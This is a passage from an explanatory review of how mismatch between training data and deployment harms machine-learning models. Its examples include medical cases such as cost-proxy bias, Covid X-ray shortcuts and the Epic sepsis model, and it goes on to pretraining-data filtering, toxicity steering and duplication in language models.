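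Measuring λ requires labels from both settings. Ben-David and colleagues assume that it is small, since otherwise there is no point in learning from the old setting alone. Other versions of the bound replace λ with a direct measure of how much P(Y | X) has changed. But Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that this measure is undefined where the two sets of inputs don't overlap. If no child is in the archive, the archive has no P(Y | X) for children, and the measure can take any value. Their own version pairs each new case with similar old ones and compares the answers within pairs. It gives a definite number even without overlap, but it needs labelled cases from both settings and assumes that the model's output changes smoothly with its input.

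### How far repairs go

Developers routinely move models to new settings and have several ways to make them work there. This complicates the mismatch claim, which has looked strong so far.

If only the mix of inputs has changed, developers can reweight the old cases, giving each a weight of P(X) in the new setting divided by P(X) in the old one. If patients over 80 are a fifth of the archive and two fifths of a new hospital's patients, each of them counts double and everyone else counts 0.75. *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (2025) obtains the weights from a classifier that estimates each case's odds of belonging to the new setting. Reweighting this way requires unlabelled cases from the new setting, an unchanged P(Y | X), and some old cases of every kind found in the new setting.

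Thin overlap makes the weighted estimate unstable even when none of these conditions fails outright. Suppose that only 50 of the archive's 50,000 films show patients over 90, but that age group makes up a fifth of the new hospital's patients. Each of those films gets a weight of 200. By the usual formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, (Σw)²/Σw², the whole archive is then equivalent to about 1,230 unweighted films. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses the common compromise of moving all the weights closer to 1, which makes the estimate more stable but leaves part of the mismatch uncorrected.

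Developers must also know which kind of shift they face, and usually they don't. *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 adaptation methods that use unlabelled cases from the new setting. Most of these methods were built for a particular kind of shift. Without labels from the new setting, a developer can't check directly which method works or how to tune it, and methods tuned without such labels did clearly worse than methods tuned with them. More unlabelled cases hardly help. In *UDA-Bench* (2024), removing up to 75 percent of them lowered accuracy by only about 1 percent. But *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) reports that just 100 labels usually brought tuning to within 1 percent of the best possible choice. In medicine, adaptation without labels has a poor record. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025)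 cites a test on American intensive care records in which several leading methods failed to improve predictions of death at new hospitals.

A model can also be trained further on labels from the new setting. In the theory of Ben-David and colleagues, if new cases carry a share α of the weight in training, the mismatch contributes only (1 − α)(½d + λ). But variance rises, because the new cases are few. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, tested such training on 7,650 pairs of old and new settings where the relation of answers to inputs differed. They wrote each table row as text and used a language model to turn it into numbers. This alone did not consistently improve robustness, but models trained on those numbers adapted well with as few as 32 labelled cases from the new setting.

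Recent results from hospitals show the same pattern, though many of them needed far more than 32 cases. *PULSE-ICU* (2025) describes an intensive care model whose discrimination at new sites averaged only about 0.65 (0.5 is chance) but rose quickly with small amounts of local data. PRISM, the emergency medicine model in *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026), initially scored about 0.784 at a second institution, below the 0.823 of a conventional method trained on local records alone. Further training there raised its score by 7.7 points to 0.861. But that training used 31,239 of the institution's visits, and a hospital with so many labelled records hardly depends on another's data. In *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* (2026), models first trained at other hospitals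 and then on all of a new hospital's data ended up about as good as models trained only on the new hospital's data.

Some of the work of adapting a model to a new site happens before training. The health-record model in *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) adapted to a new hospital with a few examples, but only after its developers had matched the two sites' medical codes, over 20 percent of which disagreed. *CardioMeta* (2026) reports a large drop in performance when a model moved from a national health survey to hospital records, partly because the survey defined diseases by standard measurements and the hospital by what doctors had written down. Limited local training recovered much of the loss.

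Broad pretraining needs the least data from the new setting, but it addresses only some mismatches. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, separate new kinds of input from misleading patterns in the training data. If every training photo was taken by day, a pretrained model may still cope with night photos because its pretraining included dark images. If 90 percent of the cats in the training photos are indoors and 90 percent of the dogs outdoors, further training on those photos teaches even a pretrained model to rely on the background. They tested 55 pretrained image models. Many did markedly better than expected on sketches, a new kind of input, but none gained more than 1.8 points on a fresh set of ordinary photos. Curating the data worked better against misleading patterns. For recognising hair colour, training on 64 carefully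 balanced photos produced a more robust model than training on the whole of a large collection of celebrity portraits.

Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine pretrained models for tabular data on three shifts. Discrimination fell by 0.003 to 0.060. The losses were smallest when models used data from other regions to predict whether people in the American South vote, and largest when they predicted high blood lead in children across levels of poverty. These modest losses support the view that mismatch is usually manageable, but they may understate the harm because discrimination does not measure calibration. Loza and colleagues describe the shift in a home-loan dataset as a change in the base rate. A change in the base rate alone would not affect how well a model ranks good and bad borrowers,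 so the fall in discrimination suggests that something else changed too.

| Repair | What has to be true | What it needs from the new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | P(Y \| X) is unchanged and every kind of case is in the old data | Unlabelled cases |
| Base-rate correction | The ill look the same in both settings, and so do the healthy | The base rate |
| Further training | The local labels record the target | Labelled cases, from dozens to thousands |
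| Broad pretraining | The pretraining data cover what is new | Nothing, except labelled cases to check the result |

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) helps in choosing a remedy by separating the fall in performance caused by changed inputs from the fall caused by a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. Reweighting the data suits the first, while the second requires recording a missing variable or collecting new cases. According to *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026), it is still an open question how similar two hospitals must be before adapting a model works better than training a new one.

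### Where wrong labels, imbalance and small size become mismatch

Under the definitions of shift, wrong labels, class imbalance and small size can all count as mismatch, though the mismatch claim treats them as separate from it. When records omit 60 percent of one group's diagnoses, P(Y | X) in the records differs from P(Y | X) among the patients, just as in concept shift. A training set balanced between ill and healthy people has the wrong base rate for almost any clinic, which is label shift. A dataset too small to include anyone over 90 has the same gap as a huge one that excluded them.

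One fault can also interfere with the repair of another. *Transfer Learning with Label Noise* (2017) shows that label noise can spoil a method that estimates a new setting's base rate from unlabelled cases. Suppose 10 percent of patients are ill in both the old and new settings, and a fifth of the old labels are flipped at random. Then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26 percent of the old cases are labelled positive. The method finds the mix of cases labelled positive and negative that best reproduces the new inputs. Since the inputs haven't changed, it estimates a base rate of 26 percent, more than twice the true rate. The correction for known error rates would recover the true 10 percent.

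It is more useful to distinguish errors that average out or that someone can model from errors that do neither. Moderate random label noise averages out. A wrong base rate persists at any sample size, but one figure from a disease registry corrects it. Missing diagnoses in one group also persist, but the same records may be usable once someone has audited that group. The distinction therefore depends on what the user knows as well as on the data, much as Bokulich and Parker allow adequacy to depend on a user's resources.

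Changing the distinction in this way somewhat weakens the claim about mismatch. If "mismatch" covers every systematic difference between data and use, then much of it is manageable, as the results with local labels show. If it covers only the differences that nobody can correct, it is unsurprising that they are the worst. An error can also be hopeless without a mismatch, since binary labels flipped at random half the time carry no information.

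The claim is partly right about detection. Anyone can count a dataset's rows and rare cases, but measuring Meng's ρ, Ben-David and colleagues' λ, or the share of diagnoses missing from one group requires information from outside the dataset, so these errors can go unnoticed for years. Local data may not reveal them either. If a second hospital's records omit the same group's diagnoses, further training on those records will raise the model's test score there while the model keeps missing the same patients.

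## What has mismatched data done in medicine and other high-stakes work?

American health systems decided who should get extra care using a model that scored well on tests but failed the patients it was tested on.

### Predicting cost in place of need

Many health systems give extra help to patients with complex needs and, because places are limited, use a model to pick the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined a widely used commercial model that predicted the cost of each patient's care as a proxy for how ill the patient was. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, judging by signs of uncontrolled illness. Removing the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Obermeyer and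 colleagues cite an industry estimate that health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year.

The bias arose because Black patients have less access to care, so health systems spend less on them than on equally ill white patients. If spending on Black patients were 20 percent lower and cost otherwise rose in proportion to illness, a Black patient would have to be 25 percent sicker than a white patient to get the same predicted cost.

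Cleaner labels would not have prevented this, because a perfectly accurate record of spending still shows the gap. More data would have made the cost predictions more precise, and balancing the numbers of Black and white patients would not have changed either group's spending. Extra features could even have made things worse. Distance to the nearest clinic, for example, might help predict cost because people who live far away get less care, and a model that used it would rank those people lower however ill they were. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) returned to this case to study how the choice of features matters when the label is a biased proxy.

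The mismatch was severe but fairly easy to repair once somebody had noticed it. Health records contain direct evidence of illness, which Obermeyer and colleagues used to find the problem, and a developer can train a model to predict that evidence instead of cost. An insurer planning next year's budget, though, would want a model that predicts cost.

The problem was harder to notice, because cost looked like a good proxy by some measures of accuracy. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the model would have passed a conventional validity check. That seems right for a check that compares predicted cost with actual cost, but comparing the scores with patients' illnesses is also fairly conventional, and it exposed the bias. Seven years after the original study, the article still lists treating cost as need among four failures that recur in health research.

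### X-rays that gave away their source

During 2020, researchers published hundreds of papers on detecting Covid-19 or predicting its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched the literature up to early October and found 415 relevant papers. They reviewed in detail the 61 that documented their methods well enough (62 in the version published in 2021) and judged none of the models fit for clinical use.

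In 16 of the 61 papers, the comparison X-rays came from a pneumonia dataset of children aged one to five, while the Covid patients were adults. A model could therefore score well just by telling adults from children, and a model that had learned only this would diagnose Covid in every adult patient.

Mixing collections can cause the same problem even when everyone in them is an adult. Roberts and colleagues cite an experiment that removed the lungs from the images. A model could still identify which collection an image came from, with discrimination between 0.92 and almost 1. Roberts and colleagues also describe teams that trained on "Frankenstein datasets", which are assembled from other datasets and released under a new name. The makers of one such dataset combined several others without realising that one of them already contained another. Teams that used these datasets could unknowingly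 test a model on images it had trained on.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built models the same way as published Covid detectors to see what such models relied on. They used 408 X-rays with Covid, taken mostly from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 without Covid, all from a single American hospital. The models did well on new X-rays from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

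The models had learned shortcuts, which are features that correlate with the answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the disease. One was the style of the small letter that technicians put on an X-ray to mark left or right, which differed between the sources. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers in one pair of films, the Covid patient's marker raised the predicted log odds of Covid for the other patient's film by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million. Moving the shoulders to the top of a film, where they tended to be in the Covid images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

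DeGrave and colleagues also tested other explanations. Simpler models, which some researchers expected to be less prone to shortcuts, lost just as much performance. The gap also remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of Covid in it. They checked this because the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected patient can have a normal X-ray, so the labels might have meant different things in the two places.

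These data had about 275 films without Covid for each film with it. Discarding films to balance the classes would not have helped, because every Covid film would still come from one source and every other film from another. Adding films from the same sources would have left the same flaw. On such data, the rule "this film came from a publication" is right exactly as often as the rule "this patient has Covid", so training cannot distinguish the rule we want from the other.

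The remedy is to collect films with and without Covid from the same hospitals, under the conditions in which the model will be used. Collecting both kinds from the same region may not be enough. DeGrave and colleagues also trained models only on Spanish films, gathered in one region by one research team, and these models did badly on the American set. The films without Covid came from a single hospital and the Covid films from several, at different times, which apparently left enough differences between the two groups for the models to use as a shortcut.

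Testing at another hospital is the usual safeguard, but only 13 of the 61 papers that Roberts and colleagues reviewed reported it. In one of those 13, the model was tested on data it had also been trained on. An outside test can also miss a shortcut that works at both hospitals. For example, sicker patients may have their X-rays taken from the front instead of from behind because they can't stand. A model can recognise this at any hospital, so it would pass the outside test partly by detecting which patients were too ill to stand.

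These models date from 2020, but newer ones can have the same problem. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found in 2024 that broad pretraining does little to stop a model from learning misleading patterns in the data developers later train it on.

### Predicting what doctors already know

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of American hospitals use software from Epic Systems, which offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The model's weakness was probably not a lack of data, since Epic developed and tested the first version on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

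Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested that version on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7 percent of which involved sepsis. Its discrimination was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. It raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Of the 843 cases it caught, only 183 were patients who had not received antibiotics in time, the group an alert could have helped most.

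Epic had reported discrimination of 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Hospitals wanted a warning before that point, so the Michigan team ignored any score that came after a clinician had acted. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, since the two sides had defined sepsis and its timing differently. At least part of the drop therefore came from the change in definitions rather than the change of hospital.

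The model's performance also varied by hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites outside tests of the first version in which discrimination ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

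Wrong labels and mismatch are harder to separate in this case than in the others. Hospitals and departments bill differently, so some labels were wrong, and cleaner ones would have helped. But even if every billing code had been correct, the recorded onset would still have been the moment when somebody acted. To fix that, Epic had to change the target by choosing a different definition of sepsis.

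Epic released the second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) explains that each hospital trains this version on its own records, with labels based on a clinical definition called Sepsis-3. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared it with the first version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

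| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination at the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis, if the model catches 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Version 2 did better at every site, so matching the data to the task seems to have worked. But we can't tell how much each change contributed, because Epic also replaced the type of model, and every site had trained it locally before the study began. Sites still needed very different alert settings. To catch 60 percent of cases, one system had to set its alert at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or get far too many alerts.

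Version 2 gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, and the study's 60 percent figure excludes patients who developed sepsis before then. In Michigan, these patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases, so the model caught about 42 percent of the total there.

The new labels also keep part of the original mismatch. This study counts a patient as having had sepsis only if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics. Hospitals would most want a model to find the patients whose sepsis nobody noticed, but these patients are labeled as not having it, so a correct alert would count as a false alarm in both training and testing.

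Hospitals kept using version 1 after its failure was published. Wong, Currey and colleagues report that in August 2025, 95 organisations with a total of 731 hospitals used version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

### Faults that take years to appear

Outside medicine, some of the best evidence comes from interviews. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews from mid-2020 with 53 people who built AI for high-stakes uses in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. About a third worked in health, and others worked on problems such as crop disease, loans, landslides and poaching. The researchers asked about data cascades, their term for chains of harmful effects that start with a problem in the data and show up later. Ninety-two percent of those interviewed had experienced at least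 one, and 45 percent at least two. The slowest took two to three years to appear, almost always after deployment.

Many of the faults were mismatches between clean training data and messier real-world conditions. A team in India that used cameras to detect traffic violations found that wind or rain could shift a camera slightly and make the model fail. Another team's model compared satellite images from before and after a landslide, but it could misclassify new houses, roads or clouds as landslides. A clean-energy project trained a model on satellite data from the north-eastern United States but could not use it in the project's target area, where the terrain, clouds and pollution were different.

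Cleaning the data can itself create a mismatch. Some developers trained models on spotless photographs to detect eye disease, and the models then failed when there were specks of dust on the images. Anyone who graded the photographs without considering how the model would be used would have preferred the spotless ones. A few teams added noisy images on purpose, and one developer remarked that this lowers the quality of the dataset but makes the model better. It lowers quality only in the sense of cleanliness, since the noise makes the training data more like the photographs the model will be used on. This has since become common advice, and Google PAIR's guidebook for people who design AI products recommends letting some noise into training data for the same reason.

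For a wildlife project in India, a team built a model to predict where poachers would strike, but patrollers told them the locations were wrong. Most of the poaching attacks were missing from the data. More data might not have helped here either. If rangers record attacks mainly where they patrol, more records will make the model more confident about the places they already watch. Rangers who followed its predictions could then leave other areas open to poachers, and would collect next year's data from the same places.

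These accounts are less reliable than the medical studies because they are developers' own recollections, and nobody measured the models' errors. Sambasivan and colleagues found their interviewees partly through personal contacts and referrals, so the 92 percent may not hold for the whole field. That figure is the share of interviewees who had ever had such a problem, not the share of projects that failed.

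### How often is mismatch the cause?

All of these cases are known because something went wrong. They show that mismatched data can pass ordinary tests and still do serious harm, but not that mismatch is the most common cause of failure. Mismatch is probably overrepresented among well-known failures, because ordinary tests are much better at catching the other faults before release.

Suppose that out of 1,000 projects, 300 have too little data and 50 have the wrong target. If testing stops 95 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second, developers will release 15 models with too little data and 45 with the wrong target. Mismatch would then account for a seventh of the faulty projects but three quarters of the faulty models released. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a developer starting a project should perhaps worry more about having too little data, while a hospital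 buying a finished model should perhaps worry more about mismatch.

The review by Roberts and colleagues comes closer to a real count because they did not choose papers for having failed. They rated each of the 61 papers for risk of bias in four areas, and 54 had a high risk in at least one.

| What they rated | High risk of bias | Low risk of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of patients | 45 | 6 |
| Features | 4 | 19 |
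| Outcome labels | 11 | 24 |
| Analysis, including sample size | Most | 10 |

Roberts and colleagues rated most of the rest as unclear. In 38 papers, a neural network had learned its own features, which are too abstract to check for bias. Most of the unclear labels came straight from the makers of public datasets. In the table, the choice of patients was a problem about four times as often as the labels, but this doesn't clearly support the mismatch claim, because the ratings on patients also reflect doubts about labels. One reason for a poor rating on patients was that anybody could upload images to the public collections, so nobody could be sure that the patients really had Covid.

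Small datasets were also common. Of the 32 diagnostic studies for which Roberts and colleagues could count the images, 19 had used fewer than 2,000 to develop the model. Small numbers of Covid patients, and the resulting imbalance, were among the main reasons for poor ratings on analysis. A study could have several faults, though, and the ratings don't show which one made its model unusable. For example, a study that compared 200 adults with toddlers would have needed both more patients and a comparison group closer in age.

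Sambasivan and colleagues counted triggers instead. The most common, reported by 55 percent of the people they interviewed, was contact with a changeable physical world, as with the traffic cameras. A lack of expertise in the subject (43 percent), conflicting incentives (32 percent) and poor documentation (21 percent) followed. The most common trigger is close to distribution shift, so this again gives mismatch some support. But random label noise, class imbalance and small size were not listed as separate triggers, so we can't tell from the count whether they matter less.

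To settle the question, somebody would have to take a random sample of projects, including those that developers abandoned before release, and work out which repair would have saved each one. DeGrave and colleagues did part of this for a single kind of model by changing one thing at a time. Doing it for a large sample would be expensive, and impossible wherever companies keep their data and failures private.

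## What does "high-quality data" mean for language models?

The sepsis model and the model that predicted the cost of care each had one job, so anyone could compare its data with that job. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, have no single job. In the first stage, pretraining, developers train them to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web. People then use the same model to write code, summarise contracts or answer medical questions.

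Wu's survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) finds no agreed definition of data quality for language models, though nearly all earlier studies use the term to mean correctness or cleanness. Developers still describe their pretraining text as "high-quality". Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, uses the phrase for 23.8 trillion tokens. In practice, "high-quality" often means that a classifier gave the text a high score.

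### How developers filter web text

The usual raw material is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied standard filters to a random sample of it. Keeping only English left 28 percent of the text. A fuller set of simple rules, which also removes repetitive pages, left 13 percent. Removing duplicates and making a final selection with a classifier left 2.1 percent.

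To build such a classifier, developers choose a small set of text they trust, such as Wikipedia, and train a program to tell it from ordinary web text. The classifier then estimates how likely each web page is to come from the trusted set. Developers keep the pages with the highest scores and call the score "quality". *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) is unusually explicit in defining quality as a classifier's predicted usefulness for pretraining, "not intrinsic document quality".

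The choice of trusted text implies a task, even if nobody states one. For DCLM-Baseline, a widely used filtered dataset, researchers tried many candidates as trusted text and compared the resulting models on benchmarks, the standard tests of language models. They chose explanations from the forum Reddit and a set of artificial instructions and answers.

### Selecting text to match a benchmark

In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when developers openly choose pretraining data to match benchmarks. They agree that data quality is "inherently task-dependent".

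They first convert ten million sampled web documents and the practice questions from some benchmarks into lists of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers. Next, they rank the documents by similarity to each question and score every document by its best rank for any question. Finally, they train a fast classifier to predict which documents score in the top tenth, and run it over the whole collection.

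Mizrahi and colleagues compared this with other selection methods by training more than 500 models. When they selected data for ten standard benchmarks, their models needed 2.1 times less compute to match the scores of models trained on DCLM-Baseline's selection (1.8 times less on one collection of web text and 2.5 on another), and 4.7 times less to match models trained on unselected data. Selecting for the test questions instead of the practice questions made almost no difference, so the gain probably didn't come from leaked answers.

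They also targeted one benchmark at a time. The table shows the percentage of questions that models with 7 billion parameters answered correctly. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and guessing gets about 25 percent right. In Lambada, the model has to predict the last word of a passage, and TriviaQA consists of factual questions.

| Benchmark used to select the text | MMLU | Lambada | TriviaQA | Average of all ten |
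|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.0 | 59.2 | 25.3 | 56.9 |
| Lambada | 26.2 | 75.5 | 25.5 | 52.1 |
| TriviaQA | 42.2 | 67.0 | 48.8 | 58.7 |
| All ten | 48.9 | 74.0 | 40.4 | 62.3 |

The model trained on the text that was best for Lambada did barely better than guessing on MMLU. This is good evidence that data quality depends on the task, since all four models had the same design and amount of training and differed only in how their training text was selected.

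Selecting text for all ten benchmarks avoids most of these losses but lowers scores on other benchmarks. In a longer training run, the model trained on this text had the best average on the ten, 66.5 against 64.8 for DCLM-Baseline, but scored 44.2 against 46.3 on 39 others. When Mizrahi and colleagues selected text for those 39 instead, the model scored 46.4 on them and 65.0 on the original ten. The ten benchmarks were therefore a fairly narrow target, even though they cover world knowledge, common sense and language, and aiming at the broader set reduced the average on the ten only slightly.

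The different selections also did not converge on one body of good text. DCLM-Baseline and the selection aimed at the 39 benchmarks gave nearly identical results but shared only 32 percent of their documents. Selecting text that resembled Wikipedia, a common choice of trusted set, did no better on the ten benchmarks than applying no selection.

How strict to be depends on compute. Mizrahi and colleagues tried keeping the top 3, 10, 30 and 100 percent of one collection. Keeping 3 percent was best for models trained with 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, 10 percent at around 10²², and 30 percent at 10²³. They summarise the trend as

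best share (in percent) = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

where C is the number of operations, so the best share doubles when compute grows sixteenfold. The figure for 10²³ is an extrapolation, because the models used to fit the curve stopped at 6 × 10²¹.

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar trend with ordinary quality classifiers and found no clear one. They suspect the extrapolation explains the difference. But going by the model sizes they list, their largest run used about 9 × 10²⁰ operations, and Mizrahi and colleagues found that 3 percent was the best share up to 10²¹. The two results may therefore be compatible.

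### What a quality score measures

Nait Saada and colleagues tested developers' common assumption that filtering brings the training text closer to the trusted set. They trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections. Accuracy on a benchmark of school science questions generally rose. But with most of the trusted sets, prediction of the trusted text improved at first and then got worse as filtering became stricter. With two of the sets, strict filtering left the model worse at this than no filtering did.

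The explanation lies in what a classifier computes. Let T(x) be how common documents like x are in the trusted set, and W(x) how common they are on the web. A perfect classifier trained on equal numbers of each gives the score

s(x) = T(x) / (T(x) + W(x))

This score rises with the likelihood ratio T(x)/W(x), so a document scores highly if it is much more common in the trusted set than on the web, even if it is not typical of the trusted set.

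| Kind of text | Share of trusted set | Share of web | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | 30% | 1% | 30 | 0.97 |
| Ordinary articles | 60% | 30% | 2 | 0.67 |
| Menus and adverts | 10% | 69% | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Keeping the top 31 percent of the web removes the menus and adverts, which should help the model predict the trusted set. Keeping only the top 1 percent also removes every article, so the model would learn from answers alone, even though articles make up most of the trusted set.

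Benchmark scores can still rise because trusted sets contain poor text too. Nait Saada and colleagues divided one trusted set into tenths by score. Stricter filtering steadily improved prediction of the top tenth, which most resembled the science questions, but made prediction of the bottom tenth much worse. Filtering in effect discards the part of the trusted set that resembles ordinary web text, which helps if the benchmark resembles the rest. With a trusted set of mathematical web pages, the strictest filter lowered accuracy, probably because the text it kept was too specialised.

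Nait Saada and colleagues also report that training on filtered text can give higher accuracy than training on the trusted set itself (53.8 percent against 50.1). Because the original curated set was too small to train on, the trusted set in this comparison was the top 20 percent of web text as ranked by an earlier classifier. The filtered text was the top 1 percent as ranked by a second classifier trained on that trusted set. The experiment shows that a second, stricter round of filtering helped, which is a weaker result than beating carefully curated text.

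A classifier can also pick up features that have little to do with usefulness, as the Covid models picked up the lettering on X-rays. One trusted set contained mostly short documents, and the classifier trained on it gave short web pages higher scores. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested the effect of style by having a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents to read like Wikipedia articles, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. Three classifiers that rate educational value from 0 to 5 then scored both versions. The average score rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6, and scores rose in all 26 subject areas tested. With a pass mark of 3, about 5 to 7 percent of the documents failed originally but passed after rewriting.

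These classifiers had learned from a language model's ratings, which seem to be the source of the problem. Human raters scored 100 documents an average of 0.77 points lower than the language model did. However, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz picked documents whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the typical gap may be smaller. It is also unclear how much of the style effect is a mistake, since clear presentation may make a text easier to learn from. Other developers rewrite web pages for that reason. Settling the question would require training models on the documents that passed only after rewriting.

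### Toxic text that made a model easier to correct

Many developers remove toxic text before pretraining so that the model won't imitate it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added some instead. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The amount of clean text was fixed, and the posts made up between 0 and 25 percent of the total.

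They then tried three ways of making the finished models less toxic. The first was prompting them to use respectful language. The second was preference training, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The third was steering, which finds a direction in the model's internal activity that separates toxic text from other text, and pushes the activity away from that direction while the model writes. The table gives toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 for one set of test prompts. The loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

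| Treatment | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without treatment, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained on clean data, but with every treatment it was less toxic. Strong steering damaged its general ability more, so the fairest comparison is at a similar loss. The weakly steered 4chan model was less toxic than the strongly steered clean model and had a much lower loss. On a second set of prompts, the strongly steered clean model was less toxic than the weakly steered 4chan model, but it again had a higher loss.

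Li and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen little toxic text represents toxicity poorly, mixing it with other concepts, so suppressing toxicity disturbs those concepts too. They found the predicted overlap in a tiny artificial model. In the larger models, a simple classifier applied to their internal activity recognised toxic text slightly better when the models' training data included 4chan.

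The experiment's small size limits what it can show. Li and colleagues trained each version only twice, and toxicity after steering rose again when 4chan exceeded 10 percent. Reflection AI's model has 500 times as many parameters and was trained on about a thousand times as much text. In a collection that large, even 0.1 percent is 24 billion tokens, more than all the clean text in this experiment. If the benefit depends on the amount of toxic text rather than its share, the best percentage could be far below 10. The 4chan models were also trained on more text in total, and the experiment didn't test extra text from a harmless forum, though a little more text alone seems unlikely to explain such large effects.

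Another option is to rewrite the text to remove toxicity while keeping its meaning. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that this made models substantially less toxic, with negligible effect on their performance in other tasks. This is probably the better approach for a developer who doesn't plan to correct the model later.

Whether removing data helps also depends on what the developer wants to control. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing a whole subject from pretraining, token by token, made it easier to train a model to refuse questions on that subject. The model only has to distinguish familiar material from unfamiliar. That distinction is less useful for toxic writing, which mostly uses words the model has seen in harmless contexts. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) supports keeping examples of bad behaviour, but notes that developers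 may still need to remove some material, such as detailed accounts of how they monitor a model's reasoning.

### Garbled text and duplicates

Some faults seem harmful for almost any use. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, trained models on text in which repeated documents supplied 10 percent of the tokens. Moderate repetition generally did more harm than repeating a large set a few times or a tiny set very many times. In the worst case, with documents repeated on the order of a hundred times, a model with 344 million parameters performed no better than one trained without repeats on two thirds of the compute. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports nearly the same pattern in very different kinds of text, so the harm doesn't seem to depend on the subject.

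Random noise can ruin a training run. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, inserted random tokens into clean documents and repeated each run with 20 random seeds. None of the clean runs failed. With noise, the loss in some runs shot up and did not recover, and this happened more often in larger models, especially those with many layers. The most harmful noise they found was made from just five different tokens. When it made up only 5 percent of the data's tokens, a model with 35 layers failed in 15 percent of runs. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025), which drew noise from the whole vocabulary, had found only modest harm.

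Nait Saada and colleagues offer a definition of quality that uses no trusted set. One dataset is cleaner than another if

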